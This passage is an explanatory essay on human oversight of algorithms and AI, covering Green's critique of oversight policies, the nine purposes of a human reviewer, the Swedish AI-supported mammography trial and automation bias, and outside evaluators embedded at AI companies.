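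Governments have since promised to keep humans involved. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026).

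"Control" is stronger than "involved". An officer who approves a list of targets without examining it is involved in the decision, so Bessent's version would permit the button-pressing that Article 36 rejected in 2015. China's version sounds stricter, but it doesn't specify whether people must control each attack, each weapon or only the decision to go to war.

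## Can oversight be arranged so that people can really intervene?

Governments that promise to keep a human involved usually assume that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and official guidance, and concludes that this assumption is mostly false. Green thinks requirements for human oversight can do harm, because they reassure people about systems that agencies shouldn't be using.

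### Green's case against oversight policies

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone click a button. Other documents require that officials be free to override the machine. Green argues that officials usually have this freedom already and tend to use it badly. He cites American judges who overrode recommendations to release defendants, and police in London who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

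The most demanding documents call for "meaningful" oversight, in which a reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it, and considers all relevant information. Green finds problems with each part. Letting reviewers disagree doesn't help when they do so in the wrong cases. In experiments, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check.

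If people can't oversee a system effectively, making them responsible for it mainly changes who gets blamed for its errors. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, as Green accepts, but they hadn't made the decision to use such a system.

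Green also argues that better reviewers would leave some problems unsolved. If the police use facial recognition to watch a whole city, a reviewer who removes every false match makes the surveillance more accurate and harder to oppose.

Green would instead require an agency to justify a system before using it, starting with a report on whether an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. An agency could largely automate a routine decision if the algorithm has performed well, but should leave a decision that needs judgment to people if the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

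The report would also have to show that the proposed overseers can do their job. Green wants this tested in experiments, first with ordinary volunteers, because that is quick, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency would then publish the report, and couldn't start using the system until the public or an elected body approved. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule since 2018, which requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

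An agency that had to publish and defend its method would have had trouble getting Robodebt's income averaging approved. Green's procedure offers less protection against a system that works as intended but treats an unpopular group harshly, because a majority may be happy with it. The experiments could also give misleading results, because volunteers reading summaries in a laboratory would have much less to go on than Allegheny's call screeners, who had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history. Waiting for proof also does harm if people are deciding badly without the algorithm. In Larimer County, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child protection workers could see a risk score.

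### Nine reasons to have a person there

The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price share much of Green's pessimism and cite his evidence in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They mainly complain that regulators add a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators see that a machine lacks some human strength and add a human without asking how the two will work together.

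Crootof and her colleagues list nine purposes that a person might serve:

- correcting the system's errors or biases, or adapting its output to an unusual case
- taking over or shutting the system down in an emergency
- giving reasons for a decision
- respecting the dignity of the people it affects
- taking responsibility
- showing that somebody has done something about the risks
- slowing the system down
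- keeping a human in work
- helping other people use the system

Some reasons for putting a person in the process are better than others, and each requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who gives reasons for it only has to understand it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power at all, though few employers would admit that this is the job's purpose. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to state the purpose, or make the organisation state it, so that others can check whether the person has what the job requires.

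They also want rules for the whole arrangement and find good examples in older industries. American railway rules for automatic train control assume that operators have limited memory and attention. Designers must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, give warnings early enough to act on, and put urgent information in the centre of the screen. Companies must write down what they assume about human performance so they can later compare those assumptions with what happens. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear regulator began to require control rooms that reflect research on how people use machines, and its design guidelines run to 563 pages.

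These rules benefit from a clear goal, since everybody agrees that a train crash is a failure. Crootof and her colleagues concede that it's much harder to regulate for fairness or dignity, which people define differently.

Green and Crootof and her colleagues all favour testing how people and a system work together. When that evidence is missing, Green would keep the system out of use. Crootof and her colleagues take no position on whether to use it, partly because, they say, they disagree among themselves. Green wants proof that oversight improves outcomes such as accuracy and fairness, while Crootof and her colleagues also recognise reasons for involving a person that are unrelated to improving decisions.

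Suppose a benefits agency has an official phone every claimant before it stops a payment, and a trial shows that the calls don't make its decisions more accurate. Under Green's rule, the agency couldn't present the calls as a safeguard against mistakes. Crootof and her colleagues could still defend them as a way of treating claimants with respect, provided that the officials have time to listen. But an agency could promise accuracy, fail the test, and then claim that respect was the purpose all along. Requiring it to state the purpose before the test would prevent this, and neither Green nor Crootof and her colleagues have an obvious reason to object.

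### Sending attention where it is needed

The best evidence that a different arrangement can help comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that the second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. At 50 scans an hour, a rate they use in their calculations, each extra cancer found takes about 45 hours of second readings.

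A trial that began in 2021 tested whether AI could better direct radiologists' effort. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual two readings or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans with a score of 10 got two readers, and the rest got one. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or higher, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the scan themselves before turning the marks on.

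Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported how many cancers the radiologists found and how many readings this took. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings:

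| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found a larger share of the cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Lång and colleagues had already found the same reduction in interim results from 80,000 women. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse than the usual method.

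The interim figures help explain how so much less reading could be enough. Radiologists found one cancer per roughly 5,000 scans scored 1 to 7, one per 212 scored 8 or 9, and one per 14 scored 10. Only 7 per cent of scans scored 10, so the second reader could concentrate on the women most likely to have cancer.

### Did the radiologists catch the AI's errors?

The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it provides much less evidence on whether radiologists notice the software's errors. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show what the radiologists added. A tool that is usually right can improve overall results even if people follow it when it is wrong, as physicians often did in the 2026 primary care trial.

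The radiologists didn't accept every alarm. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1 per cent for risk, unless the alarm was obviously false. In the interim results, they dismissed the alarms for 301 of these 490 women and recalled the other 189, of whom 136 had cancer. To find out how many dismissals were mistakes, somebody would have to check which of the 301 women later developed cancer in the place the software had marked.

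The AI can also make the opposite error and give a low score to a woman who has cancer. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7 in the interim results, but the number they missed there matters more. A radiologist who relaxes after seeing a low score will miss cancers. Lång and colleagues argue that the AI did not seem to cause harmful automation bias, because false alarms didn't increase, but a count of false alarms doesn't measure these misses. The final results are more reassuring, since women in the AI group had no more cancers between screenings than the others, though they don't show how often a radiologist overcame a misleading score.

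The designers wanted the score to influence radiologists, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, found that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans the AI had labelled normal, 30 seconds on those it had not classified, and 99 seconds on those for which it raised a "safety net" alert. This is efficient if the labels are right, but it leaves radiologists little time to notice when a "normal" label is wrong.

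Some of the extra cancers found in the Swedish trial may not have needed finding. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more at screening, but doctors diagnosed only about 11 fewer between screenings. The other 65 or so could be cancers that would have appeared later or would never have caused harm. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, with no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, so early detection is the more likely explanation for most of them.

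The trial also gave radiologists regular practice without AI, because they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read. An ordinary hospital would have little reason to arrange such practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but the drop is a reason to keep measuring how well people do without the software. All the Swedish readings took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one brand of software.

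### Making people answer first

The Swedish radiologists formed a view before they saw the AI's marks, but they already knew its score. Under a stricter rule, people see none of the AI's output until they have committed to an answer. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, calls this one promising and cites experiments in which it improved the decisions people made when using an algorithm.

In another Swedish study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This worked better than conventional reading, but so did showing radiologists the score in the larger trial, so the result is only a weak reason to hide the score from them.

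Other results are less encouraging. The clinicians in the ear disease experiment answered before they saw the AI's diagnosis, but when they disagreed with it and kept their own answer, they were usually wrong. Urbanside's radiologists were also supposed to form their own view first, and two of the three departments largely ignored the tool.

Neither of these studies compared people who answered first with similar people who saw the AI's answer immediately, so they can't show that answering first made anyone stubborn. The rule seems most useful when the reviewer knows things the system doesn't, because it gets that knowledge on record before the AI's answer can influence the reviewer. If the system is better at the task, answering first may only give people a worse answer to defend.

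### Redesigning the job

For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas and colleagues held four workshops to find out what would help overseers. Participants from psychology and computer science first oversaw an AI grading system, then discussed the experience and designed interfaces for oversight. They wanted to understand their task and responsibilities, see how the AI reached its decisions, make a meaningful contribution, and work with colleagues.

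These wishes fit the experience of others who did the job for longer. The statistics tutors lost interest when they couldn't see their comments having any effect, and the radiation oncology staff valued a display of their colleagues' reasons for overriding the AI. But people's preferences are an uncertain guide to what makes them effective. The workshop participants wanted insight into the AI's decisions, yet some of the experiments Green cites found that explanations increased misplaced trust. It would take a further experiment to find out whether people catch more errors with the interfaces the workshops proposed.

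### Planted errors, staffing and permission to disagree

Planted errors work well for measuring oversight, as the experiment with misleading mammogram suggestions showed. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, so a certificate from such training is poor evidence that someone can oversee a system. The EDPS recommends using planted errors, but that doesn't establish whether they also keep people alert in everyday work.

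The evidence on staffing comes mainly from mammography. A second reader finds a few more cancers, and the Swedish trial shows that an organisation can use second readers selectively without finding fewer cancers. In that trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. These findings don't establish how many minutes a Cigna doctor or a benefits official needs to review a case. An employer could find out by randomly assigning reviewers different caseloads and counting how many planted errors they catch.

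Evidence on protecting people who disagree is even thinner. The Swedish radiologists rejected more than 60 per cent of the highest-risk alarms, so people can disagree often when the decision is clearly theirs, but there was no comparison group with less authority. Crootof and colleagues describe a harder situation in the United States, where many states require doctors to consult an algorithm before they prescribe opioids. Its maker insists that the score doesn't replace a doctor's judgment, but that assurance gives little protection to doctors who ignore a high score and alone bear the risk of prosecution for overprescribing.

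People also need something safe to fall back on. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and, against his orders, decided not to respond with force. The captain of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain also had good reason to distrust his ship's new navigation system, which kept going wrong. He often switched it to manual mode, without knowing that this removed several safeguards. In 2017 the crew lost track of which station was steering, and the ship hit another vessel. Ten sailors died, and the Navy charged the captain with homicide.

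### Outsiders inside AI laboratories

People who review individual decisions can rarely question whether the organisation should be running the system at all. Two AI companies have recently given outsiders a role that might let them do so. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

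OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These rights let assessors look and publish, but not stop a training run or the release of a model. An assessor who finds something dangerous has to persuade the company, or publish and hope that somebody else acts. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners are backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR depends mainly on its reputation and the company's cooperation.

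The arrangements meet part of Green's demand, because people outside the organisation can examine how it makes decisions as well as what its systems produce. Someone with an employee's access could, for example, find out whether engineers read the code changes they approve. But the companies chose their assessors, and nobody needs public approval before putting a system into use. A report published before a release may still change the decision, but if redactions or a delay hold it up until afterwards, it can only influence what the company does next.
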